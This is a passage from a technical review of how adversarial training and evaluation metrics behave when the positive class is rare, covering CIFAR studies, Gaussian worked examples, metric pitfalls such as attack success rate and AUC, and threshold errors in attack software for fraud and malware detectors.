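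Adversarial training cannot widen the gap if the imbalance ratio is at least 2 + 4D², where D is the largest difference between the class averages in any one feature. At these ratios, the best ordinary detector and the best robust detector under an L∞ budget both classify every input as negative, so both miss every positive. With D = 2, the threshold is 18 negatives per positive.

For Cauchy classes whose centres are far enough apart for the imbalance ratio and perturbation budget, robust training reduces the rare class's clean error and increases the common class's. When the centres are well separated, the threshold's shift from their midpoint is roughly proportional to the distance between them, so an attack that brings the centres together moves the threshold back towards the midpoint. With four negatives per positive, for instance, the threshold is about a third of the way from the midpoint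 to the positives' centre. For normal classes, the shift is inversely proportional to the distance, so the same attack makes it larger.

### Experiments on images

Hu and colleagues tested the predicted widening on pairs of image classes with imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. For ImageNet cars and edible fruit, adversarial training at the largest budgets widened the gap in clean accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points at a ratio of 2, 22 to 31 points at a ratio of 5, and 45 to 50 points at a ratio of 10. For handwritten 1s and 7s, which are easy to tell apart, the gap widened by only 2 to 8 points at a ratio of 10.

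Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern. Adversarial training widened the gap by 43 points in one test at a ratio of 2, but it made almost no difference at a ratio of 10, because the ordinary network already recognised almost none of the rare class. Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails in the data. After rescaling the images so that every direction had the same variance, they found that about 52% of the cat and dog images lay farther from the average than the square root of the number of dimensions, compared with 13% and 16% of the images of the two digits.

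This is weak evidence for heavy tails. The rescaling makes the average squared distance equal to the number of dimensions, and about half of a set of normally distributed points would also lie beyond that radius. A simpler explanation may be that the network was too weak for the task. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with a deeper one, ordinary accuracy on the rare class rose from 0% to 23%, although they did not consider this enough to explain the difference.

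In 2021, Wang and colleagues showed that adversarial training can greatly widen the gap between common and rare classes. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images for each of five classes and 50 for each of the other five. Attacks could change each pixel's brightness slightly, within an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the test set had equal numbers of images from every class. After ordinary training, average clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones. After adversarial training it was about sixteen times as high, and three of the five rare classes had 0% accuracy with or without an attack. Two of those three were frogs and trucks, on which the network had scored about 40% and 60% after ordinary training.

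Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks separate the classes less well. A plot of internal features from networks trained on one common and one rare class supports this, showing the classes mixed together after adversarial training but well separated after ordinary training. This fits the theory, in which an attack has an effect like moving the class centres closer together. Poorer separation may also explain why class frequency matters even for a large network. An ordinary network can often fit all its training images, after which class weights have less influence. An adversarially trained network must also fit every perturbed version of those images, and if it cannot, the weights can still shift errors from one class to the other.

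### Less robust than after ordinary training

A rare class could lose clean accuracy and still become more robust. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) compare robust accuracy directly in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*. Long-tailed data has a few common classes and a "tail" of increasingly rare ones. Self-distillation here means training the model with help from a second model fitted to balanced data.

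Their theoretical model has two normal classes, an L∞ budget ε, and n fields that each average η for one class and −η for the other. The rare class's robust error is

- after ordinary training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln R / (2√n η))
- after adversarial training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln R / (2√n(η − ε)))

The formulas differ only in the last denominator, which is smaller after adversarial training, so the rare class's robust error is always higher than after ordinary training when R is greater than 1. Cho and colleagues illustrate the model with two fields, η = 1 and ε = 0.5. At an imbalance ratio of 5, the formulas give a robust accuracy of 55.5% for the rare class after ordinary training and 33.3% after adversarial training. With equal classes, both figures would be 76%.

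This is the same effect as in the Gaussian example, with √n η in place of ‖μ‖ and √n ε as the distance the attacker can move x. Because all the fields are equally strong, there are no fragile ones for robust training to drop, so the new threshold hurts the rare class without any compensating benefit. The formulas show that adversarial training can make a rare class less robust, but not that it generally will. In Hu and colleagues' example, it does so only above 7.4 negatives per positive.

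Cho and colleagues trained networks on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy overall than ordinary training, but lower robust accuracy on the rarest class. The attack had a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. Ordinary networks tend to have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so the comparison might well come out differently there.

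In one comparison of adversarial training methods at 8/255, the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest. Standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 29.3% over all classes and 1.0% on the rarest, whose clean accuracy was 12.7%. Of three variants that also make no allowance for class size, the one with the highest overall robust accuracy, 32.4%, had the lowest on the rarest class, 0.2%. As in the Gaussian example, someone choosing among these variants by overall robust accuracy would have picked the one least robust on the rarest class.

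Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some classes are harder than others regardless of size, and that they studied only the amount of data. One of their comparisons nevertheless suggests that class frequency matters a great deal. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, standard adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 17.3% overall and 7.7% on the ten rarest classes. When they evened out the class sizes by repeating images of rare classes and removing images of common ones, the same method reached 14.9% overall and 14.1% on those ten classes. The rare classes had no new images and were no easier to recognise. However, the second network also trained for fewer passes and in smaller batches, which may account for some of the change.

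## Rarity, scarcity and class difficulty

The Gaussian example and the theory of Hu and colleagues isolate the effect of prevalence by giving both classes the same spread and assuming unlimited data. Real data rarely satisfy either assumption. If a detector has low robust recall and high robust accuracy on negatives, the cause may be low prevalence in the training objective, too few positives to learn from, positives that are harder to recognise, or negatives so varied that they surround the positives.

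### Four causes and an example of each

Low prevalence alone produces the gap already worked out for the Gaussian example with 1% positives.

Scarcity means having few positives, whatever share of the data they make up. Suppose the Gaussian example has 100 fields, with the centres still four standard deviations apart, and the detector assigns each input to the class with the nearer centre, ignoring class shares. The developer has enough negatives to locate their centre exactly, but only ten positives. The average of ten positives misses their true centre by about 0.32 standard deviations in each field, or about 3.2 over all 100 fields. New positives are still centred on the true centre, but the boundary is halfway between the negatives' centre and the estimated one. It therefore passes about 0.6 from the positives' true centre and about 2.5 from the negatives'. Robust recall is about 54%.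 With 1,000 positives it would be 93.1%, almost the same as for negatives. Extra negatives would change nothing, because their centre is already located exactly.

A class can also be harder to classify even when it isn't rare. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) proves that when one of two normally distributed classes is more spread out, the best linear detector makes more errors on that class. In the Gaussian example with equally common classes, doubling the positives' standard deviation lowers the best single threshold to −0.34. Clean accuracy is then 87.9% for positives and 95.2% for negatives, while robust accuracy is 82.1% for positives and 87.7% for negatives. Choosing the threshold to minimise robust risk instead widens the robust accuracy gap from about 6 points to about 14, which agrees with the paper's finding that robust training further favours the easier class.

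The last cause is a varied negative class. Suppose an input is one number between 0 and 100. Positives are spread evenly between 49 and 51, negatives are spread evenly over the rest of the range, and the classes are equally common. A detector that flags everything from 49 to 51 makes no errors on clean inputs. But an attacker who can shift an input by up to 0.5 can push half the positives out of that interval and only about 1% of the negatives into it, because most negatives are far from any positive and every positive is within 1 of a negative.

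| Only cause present | Clean accuracy, positives | Clean accuracy, negatives | Robust accuracy, positives | Robust accuracy, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence (1%) | 80.3% | 99.9% | 63.7% | 99.6% |
| Scarcity (ten positives, 100 fields) | 72% | 99.5% | 54% | 98% |
| Wider spread of positives | 87.9% | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.7% |
| Varied negatives | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99% |

Positives have lower robust accuracy than negatives in every row, but the cause varies. When the positives are more spread out, the attack flips 6.6% of the detected positives and 7.8% of the correctly classified negatives, so the whole gap comes from errors the detector makes without an attack. When the negatives are varied, the attack causes the whole gap.

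The causes can also combine. With varied negatives and equally common classes, the detector with the lowest robust risk flags everything from 48.5 to 51.5, so under attack it still catches every positive and misclassifies only 2% of negatives. If positives make up less than 2% of the data, the detector with the lowest robust risk flags nothing. This change could not be predicted from clean accuracy, since the classes do not overlap at any prevalence.

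### Unequal robustness on balanced data

The original CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, so no class is rare or has fewer examples than another. Benz, Zhang and colleagues still found large differences between classes in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020). Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 48.8% overall and more than 30 points lower on cats. Its clean accuracy was 78.9% overall and about 30 points lower on the worst class. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was 92.9% overall and only about 9 points lower on the worst class.

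Benz and colleagues found that changing the network or the optimiser made little difference to which classes did badly. On CIFAR-10, the class-by-class results of several ordinarily trained networks had cosine similarities above 0.93, where 1 means the same pattern. This suggests that the differences between classes come mainly from the data. Benz and colleagues attribute them to features that some classes share, as cats and dogs do.

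They also tried raising the weight of each class that did worse than average and lowering the weights of the others. The gap in robust accuracy between the average and the worst class shrank from more than 30 points to about 15. However, robust accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so roughly half of the reduction in the gap came from the drop in the average.

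More recent networks show the same pattern. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports results under a stronger attack for networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 49.8% on average and 21.3% for the worst class. On CIFAR-100, which is also balanced, it was 25.6% on average and 1.3% for the worst class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes in CIFAR-10.

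*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 public CIFAR-10 models trained in many different ways. It scored each class by how strongly a model favors the correct answer, and it treats that score as a guaranteed lower bound on the L2 margin. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten. In the model with the highest robust accuracy, automobiles scored 0.62 and cats 0.28.

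Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have more unequal scores across classes, because the difference between the best and worst class grows with the average score. Relative to the average, however, their five highest-scoring models are less unequal than their five lowest-scoring ones. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all classes score the same, is between 0.11 and 0.14 for the top five and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the bottom five.

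### Spread and similarity

Lee and colleagues tested whether a class is hard because its images vary a lot or because they resemble those of another class. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat images and four classes of vehicles or other non-animals. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Since the cat images were the same, their variety cannot explain the change.

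In another test, they paired birds in turn with deer, horses and trucks, which are increasingly distant from birds. Accuracy on birds rose with the distance, and the gap between the two classes shrank. They also prove that, for two normally distributed classes with unequal spreads, moving the centres apart reduces both the wider class's error and the gap.

Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no clear relation to its variance. This correlation is weaker evidence than the cat experiment, because Lee and colleagues measured the distances inside an adversarially trained network. Classes that the network confuses will tend to be close together there, whatever the cause of the confusion.

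The work of Lee and colleagues also suggests a way to diagnose the cause of a gap when there are several classes. A network trained on imbalanced data tends to mistake rare classes for common ones. In their experiments on balanced data, the network mostly mistook cats for similar classes such as dogs, not for the easy classes. A two-class detector classifies every missed positive as negative, so the developer would have to divide the negatives into subtypes and see which ones the missed positives resemble.

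### More examples of the rare class

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked whether a shortage of rare examples limits accuracy even when the training method corrects for class shares. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images, set a fifth of these aside for validation, and tested on 1,000 of each. The training loss gave dogs more weight to offset the imbalance. They then enlarged the dataset in three ways:

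- Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points.
- Adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.
- Adding both, with five cats for each dog, gave less than 2 points more than adding only dogs.

The last two comparisons help separate scarcity from prevalence. Adding only cats reduced dogs' share of the data but not their number, and accuracy barely changed. Adding both cats and dogs increased the number of dogs while keeping their share the same, and accuracy rose substantially. The number of dogs therefore seems to have mattered much more than their share, at least when the loss compensates for that share.

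Chatterji and colleagues also prove a limit for inputs with one field and class distributions that change gradually along it. In the worst case, any method's error on a balanced test set exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

1 / (600 · n^(1/3))

where n is the number of rare examples. The number of common examples does not appear. Even a developer who knew the common class perfectly would still have to work out where the rare class is more likely, and only rare examples can show that. The cube root makes progress slow: halving this bound takes eight times as many rare examples. (A simple method that discards surplus common examples achieves the same rate.)

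"Robustness" in the paper's title means robustness to a change in class proportions between training and testing. Chatterji and colleagues did not perturb any images, so their results do not show how scarcity affects margins. The results do imply a ceiling on robust recall, because robust recall cannot exceed clean recall. But the experiment's reported accuracy is averaged over both classes, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 6-point gain came from higher recall on dogs.

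### Class identity and frequency in image benchmarks

Most studies of robustness with rare classes use the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which class sizes shrink in the dataset's fixed class order. With an imbalance ratio of 50 between the largest and smallest class, there are 5,000 airplanes, about 1,360 cats, 240 horses, 150 ships and 100 trucks. Because trucks are always rare and airplanes always common, a difference in robustness between them could reflect how many images each class has or what the images look like.

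*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks as the easy half of CIFAR-10. The three rarest classes in the benchmark, horses, ships and trucks, are all in this half, so the benchmark may understate how much a hard class would suffer from being rare. Trucks fell to 0% accuracy when Wang and colleagues made them rare. Because trucks are an easy class, this is better evidence of a frequency effect than a similar result for cats would be. *TAET* (2025) shows the effects of both frequency and difficulty in a single network, which does badly on the three rare classes but also on cats, a hard class that is the fourth largest.

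In such data, a class can seem difficult just because it is rare. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026), which does not involve attacks, measured how uncertain a network was about each class during training on the long-tailed images. Uncertainty had a correlation of −0.94 with final accuracy, which the paper takes as confirmation that uncertainty captures intrinsic difficulty and not just the number of examples. Its examples of easy classes are airplanes and cars, the two most common, and its examples of hard ones are dogs and horses. But horses are among the rarest classes in this dataset, and on balanced data they are among the easier ones, with the highest score in five of the 17 models in Shah and colleagues' comparison. A network could well be uncertain about horses simply because it saw so few.

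The total number of images also changes with the imbalance. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), standard adversarial training gave 35.5% robust accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 26.0% at a ratio of 100, but the dataset also shrank from about 20,400 images to 12,400. To control for this, Wu and colleagues compared the long-tailed dataset with the full dataset and with a smaller balanced one the same size as the long-tailed one.

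Training on the smaller balanced dataset lowered accuracy fairly evenly across classes. On the long-tailed data, accuracy was lower for the rare classes than for the common ones, with and without an attack, and the common classes were more robust than in the networks trained on balanced data. So the uneven class sizes, and not just the smaller total, shifted robustness towards the common classes. However, this comparison does not separate low prevalence from scarcity, because a rare class's share and number both differ between the two datasets. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the smaller balanced dataset has about 1,400 trucks and the long-tailed one has 100.

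### A control that separates the causes

A cleaner experiment would rotate which class is rare. With two classes, the developer trains once with cats rare and once with dogs rare, keeping the two class sizes and everything else the same. Suppose cats have a robust accuracy of 10% when rare and 45% when common, and dogs have 25% and 60%. Rarity then lowers robust accuracy by 35 points for either class, and cats are 15 points less robust than dogs at either frequency. With ten classes, ten training runs are enough to give each class each size rank once.

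Rotation does not separate prevalence from scarcity, because a class that becomes rare also loses examples. For that, the developer has to vary the number of positives and the imbalance ratio independently:

| | 1 negative per positive | 10 negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 positives | 500 negatives | 5,000 negatives |
| 5,000 positives | 5,000 negatives | 50,000 negatives |

Comparing cells across a row shows the effect of prevalence with a fixed number of positives, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of adding positives at the same prevalence. The mix of negatives should stay the same, so that a larger negative class is not also more varied. Each cell needs clean and robust accuracy for both classes, averaged over several runs.

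Several studies apply part of this design. Chatterji and colleagues varied the number of dog images and their share separately, but without attacks and always with dogs as the rare class. Wu and colleagues attacked their networks but kept the classes in the usual order. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) separates frequency from difficulty within classes, also without attacks. It makes a random fifth of the training images less frequent, drawing them evenly from every class so that the classes stay balanced, and builds another dataset around images with atypical content. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the robust gap in long-tailed CIFAR-10 comes from frequency, though Wu and colleagues' comparison makes it unlikely that class identity explains all of it.

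### A rare class that is more robust

A rare class can be the most robust if it is far enough from the others. For example, suppose three classes are normally distributed on a line, each with a variance of 1. Two common classes are centred at −1 and 1, and each makes up 49.5% of the data. The rare class is centred at 7 and makes up 1%.

The boundary between the common classes is at 0, which is 1 from either centre. With a budget of 0.5, the common classes' robust accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. The boundary between the rare class and its neighbour would be at 4 if they were equally common. The imbalance moves it by ln(49.5)/6 = 0.65 towards the rare class, to 4.65. The rare class's centre is still 2.35 from the boundary, so its robust accuracy is Φ(1.85) = 96.8%.

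Rarity lowers the class's robust accuracy to 96.8%, from the 99.4% it would have if all three classes were equally common. This 2.6-point loss is small compared with the 28-point advantage the class still has. Its neighbour would have to be about 163,000 times as common as the rare class to reduce the rare class's robust accuracy to 69.1%. Choosing the boundaries to minimise robust risk would reduce it only to 95.7%.

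On the same data, the robustness ranking changes if the detector only has to tell the rare class from everything else. Merging the common classes into one negative class removes the boundary between them, and robust accuracy on negatives rises to almost 100%. The rare class stays at 96.8% and is now the less robust of the two. A class ranking from a ten-class image benchmark therefore may not hold for a fraud or malware detector, even when the rare class is the same.

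## How metrics and test design change which class looks robust

Even with the same detector and the same attack, the choice of metric and the way a tester defines the classes can each change which class ranks as least robust. The detector in the Gaussian example, trained at 1% prevalence, has an overall robust accuracy of 99.2%. The attack flips about one in 200 correct decisions across both classes, but one in five of the positives that the detector catches.

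### One detector, several metrics

*Overall robust accuracy* is the share of all test inputs that the detector classifies correctly under attack, which equals one minus the robust risk. *Class-balanced robust accuracy* is the unweighted average of the class-wise robust accuracies. *Precision under attack* is the share of inputs flagged after the attack that are truly positive.

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It measures how well the score ranks inputs, regardless of the threshold. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. To measure AUC under attack, the tester ranks the perturbed inputs.

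The table shows these metrics for the Gaussian detector with a threshold of 1.149 and a perturbation budget of 0.5. Only the share of positives in the test set varies.

| Metric | 50% positives | 1% positives | 0.1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall robust accuracy | 81.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Attack success rate, both classes together | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Precision, both classes perturbed | 99.4% | 61.4% | 13.6% |
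| Precision, only positives perturbed | 99.9% | 88.7% | 43.8% |
| Class-balanced robust accuracy | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Robust recall | 63.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Attack success rate, positives only | 20.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| AUC, both classes perturbed | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The first four rows depend on test prevalence and the last four do not, provided the mix of examples within each class stays the same across tests. *RoMA* (2025), a study of software that attributes malware to hacking groups, gives formulas that show why. Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the data, while the pooled attack success rate weights each class by the number of its examples that the model classifies correctly before the attack. At 1% prevalence, the Gaussian detector gets about 123 negatives right for each positive it gets right, so the pooled rate is close to the negatives' own rate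 of 0.3%. A class that the detector mostly misclassifies has less weight in the pooled rate than in overall accuracy.

Precision matters to an operator because it determines how many flagged customers are honest, but the tester has to calculate it for the prevalence in deployment:

precision = π · R / (π · R + (1 − π) · F)

Here R is robust recall and F is the false-positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the Gaussian detector would have a precision of 99.9% when only positives are perturbed. In a population with one positive in a thousand, more than half of its alarms would be false.

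FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, mainly uses a related metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores roughly the prevalence, which is 0.0017 for the 2013 card payments and 0.2 for the loans in the benchmark. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between datasets, though a fall within one dataset is still informative.

### A detector that always answers "negative"

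At 1% prevalence, a detector that always answers "negative" has an overall robust accuracy of 99% but a robust recall of zero. It classifies every negative correctly and detects no positives, and no perturbation can change its answer.

A detector that catches no positives can have higher overall robust accuracy than a useful one. At a budget of 1, the ordinary Gaussian detector still catches 44.1% of positives under attack, but its overall robust accuracy is 97.9%, about one point lower than that of the detector that catches none.

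The always-negative detector has a pooled attack success rate of 0%, which would normally indicate perfect robustness. The attack success rate on positives is undefined, because the detector identifies no positives that an attack could flip. Evaluation software that records an undefined rate as zero would rank this detector first. Class-balanced robust accuracy, which is 50% for this detector, is more informative.

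The AUC of a detector that never flags anything depends on why it flags nothing. If it gives every input the same score, its AUC is 0.5 (counting ties as half). If its scores separate the classes well but its threshold is far too high, its AUC is high. With a threshold of 10, the Gaussian detector would flag practically nothing and still have an AUC of 0.983 under attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting accuracy on unperturbed inputs alongside the robust figures. For a rare-positive detector, recall on unperturbed inputs is more useful, because negatives dominate overall accuracy whether or not the inputs are perturbed.

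### What class-balanced averages hide

*TAET* notes that work on long-tailed robustness still relies mainly on plain accuracy, and proposes class-balanced robust accuracy, which it calls "balanced robustness". *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adopts this metric and also reports robust accuracy on the rare classes alone.

The separate figure is useful because a balanced average can rise while most rare classes get worse. *TAET* gives an example on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10. Under a standard 20-step attack, MART, a general form of adversarial training, has a balanced robustness of 30.1%, while AT-BSL, which adjusts the training loss for class sizes, has 26.9%. MART's average is higher because of its robustness on other classes, but AT-BSL is more robust on four of the five rarest, including ships (21.7%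 against 8.5%) and trucks (19% against 9%).

The average of the two classes' robust accuracies does not show which class is weak. The Gaussian detector's average would still be 81.7% if the accuracies for positives and negatives were swapped.

Papers also define balanced accuracy differently. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) prints a formula that divides correct positive decisions by the number of inputs flagged, and correct negative decisions by the number passed, instead of dividing each by the number of inputs in that class. The formula may be a misprint, but as printed it makes the metric depend on prevalence. For the Gaussian detector under attack, it gives 86.3% with equal classes, 80.5% with 1% positives and 56.8% with 0.1%.

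The choice of threshold also matters. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing defences, scores privacy attacks by their highest balanced accuracy at any threshold. This suits an attacker who can tune the threshold, but it would overstate the performance of a detector that operates at a different threshold. The Gaussian detector would score 93.3%, its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0, but it operates at a threshold of 1.149, where it scores 81.7%.

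### The selection effect in attack success rate

If the tester attacks only correctly classified inputs, the metrics obey a simple identity, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write out for accuracy over all classes. For the positives alone it becomes

robust recall = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate)

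Some researchers prefer the success rate because it excludes clean errors. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses it, arguing that robust accuracy depends as much on a model's clean performance as on its intrinsic robustness. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on a model's parameters, calculates the rate on the inputs each model classifies correctly, so that models with different clean accuracies can be compared.

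But the success rate still depends partly on clean performance, because clean performance determines which inputs the tester attacks. Suppose a test set has 100 positives. Sixty are obvious and score 10, and 40 are borderline and score 3. The attack can lower any score by 2.

With a threshold of 2, the detector catches all 100 positives. The attack lowers the scores of the 40 borderline positives to 1, which is below the threshold, so its success rate is 40%. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches only the 60 obvious positives. The attack lowers their scores to 8, which is still above the threshold, so its success rate is 0%.

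In both cases the detector catches the same 60 positives under attack, so robust recall is 60%. At the higher threshold, the detector looks perfectly robust only because it already misses every positive that the attack could flip. It misses 40 frauds even without an attack, although it may produce fewer false alarms.

Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the success rate, depending on how the positives' scores are spread. In the Gaussian example, raising it from 0 to 1.149 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 20.6%.

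*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes this problem in real detectors. Testers usually set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on harmless files. The detectors then catch different sets of malware, so the attack success rates have different denominators. The paper avoids this by attacking only the malware that every detector in the comparison catches.

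Comparing detectors only on the positives they all catch makes the denominators equal but can hide differences. Suppose detector A catches all 100 positives and the attack flips 20 borderline ones, while detector B catches only the 60 obvious ones and the attack flips none. On the 60 that both catch, the attack success rate is 0% for each detector, yet A has a robust recall of 80% and B has 60%. The paper also reports clean recall, but multiplying A's clean recall by the share of common positives that survive the attack would give a robust recall of 100%. Adding one weak detector to the comparison can also shrink the common set and change the figures for all the others. Robust recall avoids these problems because its denominator is every positive in the test set.

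Other papers use different denominators under similar names. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) defines evasion rate as successful evasions divided by all malware submitted to the detector. In the example with a threshold of 5, this rate is 40% if malware that the detector missed before the attack counts as evading it, and 0% if only attacked files count. *More Is Never Less* (2026) limits its success rate to malware that the detector flagged before the attack. A separate F1 score accounts for the malware the detector had already missed. This is reasonable as long as readers look at both figures.

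### Precision and the make-up of the test set

Precision under attack depends on which class the attacker changes. At 1% prevalence, the Gaussian detector's precision is 90.8% without an attack, 88.7% when attackers change only positives, and 61.4% when they also change negatives. Most of the drop to 61.4% comes from negatives that the attack turns into false alarms. For fraud and malware, the figure for attacks on positives alone is usually the relevant one.

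*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* follows this logic and leaves harmless files unchanged, but its adversarial test set contains the original malware as well as the perturbed versions. Recall on such a set is an average of clean and robust recall. If every positive in the Gaussian example had one perturbed copy, recall on the combined set would be 72.0%, halfway between the clean 80.3% and the robust 63.7%.

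Precision rises to 94.7%, higher than without an attack, because the copies double the number of positives without adding any negatives. A reader could conclude that the attack had made the detector's alarms more reliable. Replacing the original positives with the perturbed ones avoids this because it keeps the prevalence the same.

### When an attack stops at the wrong threshold

Even with the right metric, a tester gets the wrong answer if the attack uses the wrong threshold. Standard attack software often assumes a threshold of 0.5, and Cartella and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption on a credit-risk model.

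Cartella and colleagues used a public set of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of which the lender had rejected as risky. They treated the rejected applications as the positives because an attacker would want the lender to accept them. They trained boosted decision trees and chose a threshold of 0.192 to maximise the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but favours recall. On validation data, this threshold raised recall from 38.1% to 95.2% but lowered precision from 66.6% to 42.6%. On the test set, the model caught 82 (91%) of the risky applications, and the attacks targeted these.

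Three standard attacks (Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO) succeeded against none of the 82. When Cartella and colleagues kept the same model but supplied the real threshold, all three attacks succeeded against all 82.

The validation figures may explain why the first result was so extreme. About 60% of the positives that the model caught at a threshold of 0.192 scored below 0.5. For an application scoring between those two values, the software treats the attack as complete before changing anything. One application in the paper, for example, had an initial score of 0.275. Changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score to 0.127 and got the application accepted.

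If an application starts above 0.5, the software does change it but stops too early. In ZOO the problem is also in the quantity that the attack minimises. Its loss compares the probabilities of the two classes and reaches its lowest value as soon as they are equal, so nothing pushes the score any further down. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

max(score − threshold, 0)

which reaches its minimum only when the detector really would pass the input.

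By the identity above, a tester who ran only the unmodified attacks would have reported a robust recall of 91%, when the correct figure for these attacks was zero. For negatives, the same mistake means the software aims for a score of 0.5 when any score above 0.192 causes a false alarm. It may need a larger change to the input than a real attacker would, but any success it records is real. With a threshold below 0.5, the mistake therefore tends to exaggerate the robustness of positives more than that of negatives.

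Positives made up 30% of this dataset, so the result is about low thresholds rather than extreme rarity. Rare positives often lead to low thresholds, but an operator with fairly common positives would face the same problem if misses were serious enough to justify a low threshold.

A 100% success rate also does not mean that the margins were tiny, because these attacks search for the smallest change that works and have no fixed budget. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that attacks on every model it compared succeed 100% of the time if the size of the change is unlimited. It also found that attacks on one image model succeeded less often than attacks on another at a budget of 2/255, but more often at 8/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended plotting accuracy or success rate over a range of budgets, which would show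 where such curves cross.

### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on ranking

An attack designed to reduce accuracy may not reduce AUC, so AUC may not be a safe choice for rare positives, even though it depends on neither prevalence nor the threshold. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an attack that lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762.

These figures fit a test with three positives (P) and seven negatives (N). Listing the inputs from the highest score to the lowest, with a bar for the threshold, one ranking that produces them is:

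- Before the attack: P P N | N N N N N P N
- After the attack: P P N N N | N N P N N

Before the attack, the detector misclassifies two of the ten examples, with one negative above the threshold and one positive below it. AUC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive ranks higher. Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs. The top two positives each outrank all seven negatives and the last positive outranks one, for a total of 15 pairs, so AUC is 15/21, or 0.714.

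The attack lifts two more negatives over the threshold, so there are now four errors. But those negatives still score lower than the top two positives, so none of their pairs change. The last positive now scores higher than one more negative, which brings the correctly ordered pairs to 16 out of 21, or 0.762.

An attack on accuracy can leave a misclassified positive ranked above some negatives, because lowering its score further would not reduce accuracy. An attack on AUC would try to push that score below every negative's. The AUC measured under an accuracy attack is therefore only an upper bound on the AUC under the worst attack, and it can even be higher than the clean AUC.

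Hou and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same effect. Researchers generally treat AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, as a very hard test of accuracy. Yet every model they tested had a higher AUC under AutoAttack than under C&W, a single attack, though the differences were mostly small.

### Training for AUC under attack

Hou and colleagues argue that a network meant to keep a high AUC under attack should train on that goal directly. Their objective is the average, over all pairs of one positive and one negative, of

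(1 − (s₊ − s₋))²

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the perturbed positive and the perturbed negative. The loss for a pair is zero when the positive outscores the negative by exactly 1. During training, the attacker perturbs the inputs to make the average as large as possible, and the network adjusts its parameters to make it small.

Pairs make this expensive. The most harmful change to one positive depends on the scores of all the negatives, and vice versa, so the attack cannot treat each example separately. With 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives, there are 99 million pairs. Hou and colleagues avoid this by using an earlier result about the squared loss, which amounts to rewriting the average as

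(1 − (m₊ − m₋))² + v₊ + v₋

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the two classes, and v₊ and v₋ are the variances. The objective is small when the means are 1 apart and the scores within each class are close together. Once the means are known, each example contributes its own term. Hou and colleagues treat the means as extra quantities to learn, and add a penalty that, under a smoothness assumption, allows the attack to perturb each example on its own.

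The formula contains no π, so a class of 1,000 positives counts as much as a class of 99,000 negatives. The objective therefore does not reward sacrificing the rare class to reduce errors on the common one.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on long-tailed versions of three image datasets. They merged the more common half of the classes into one negative class and the rarer half into one positive class, with about nine negatives per positive. The table compares their method with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Both networks were adversarially trained with an attack that gradually became stronger, and the AUC reported under attack is the lowest over six attacks.

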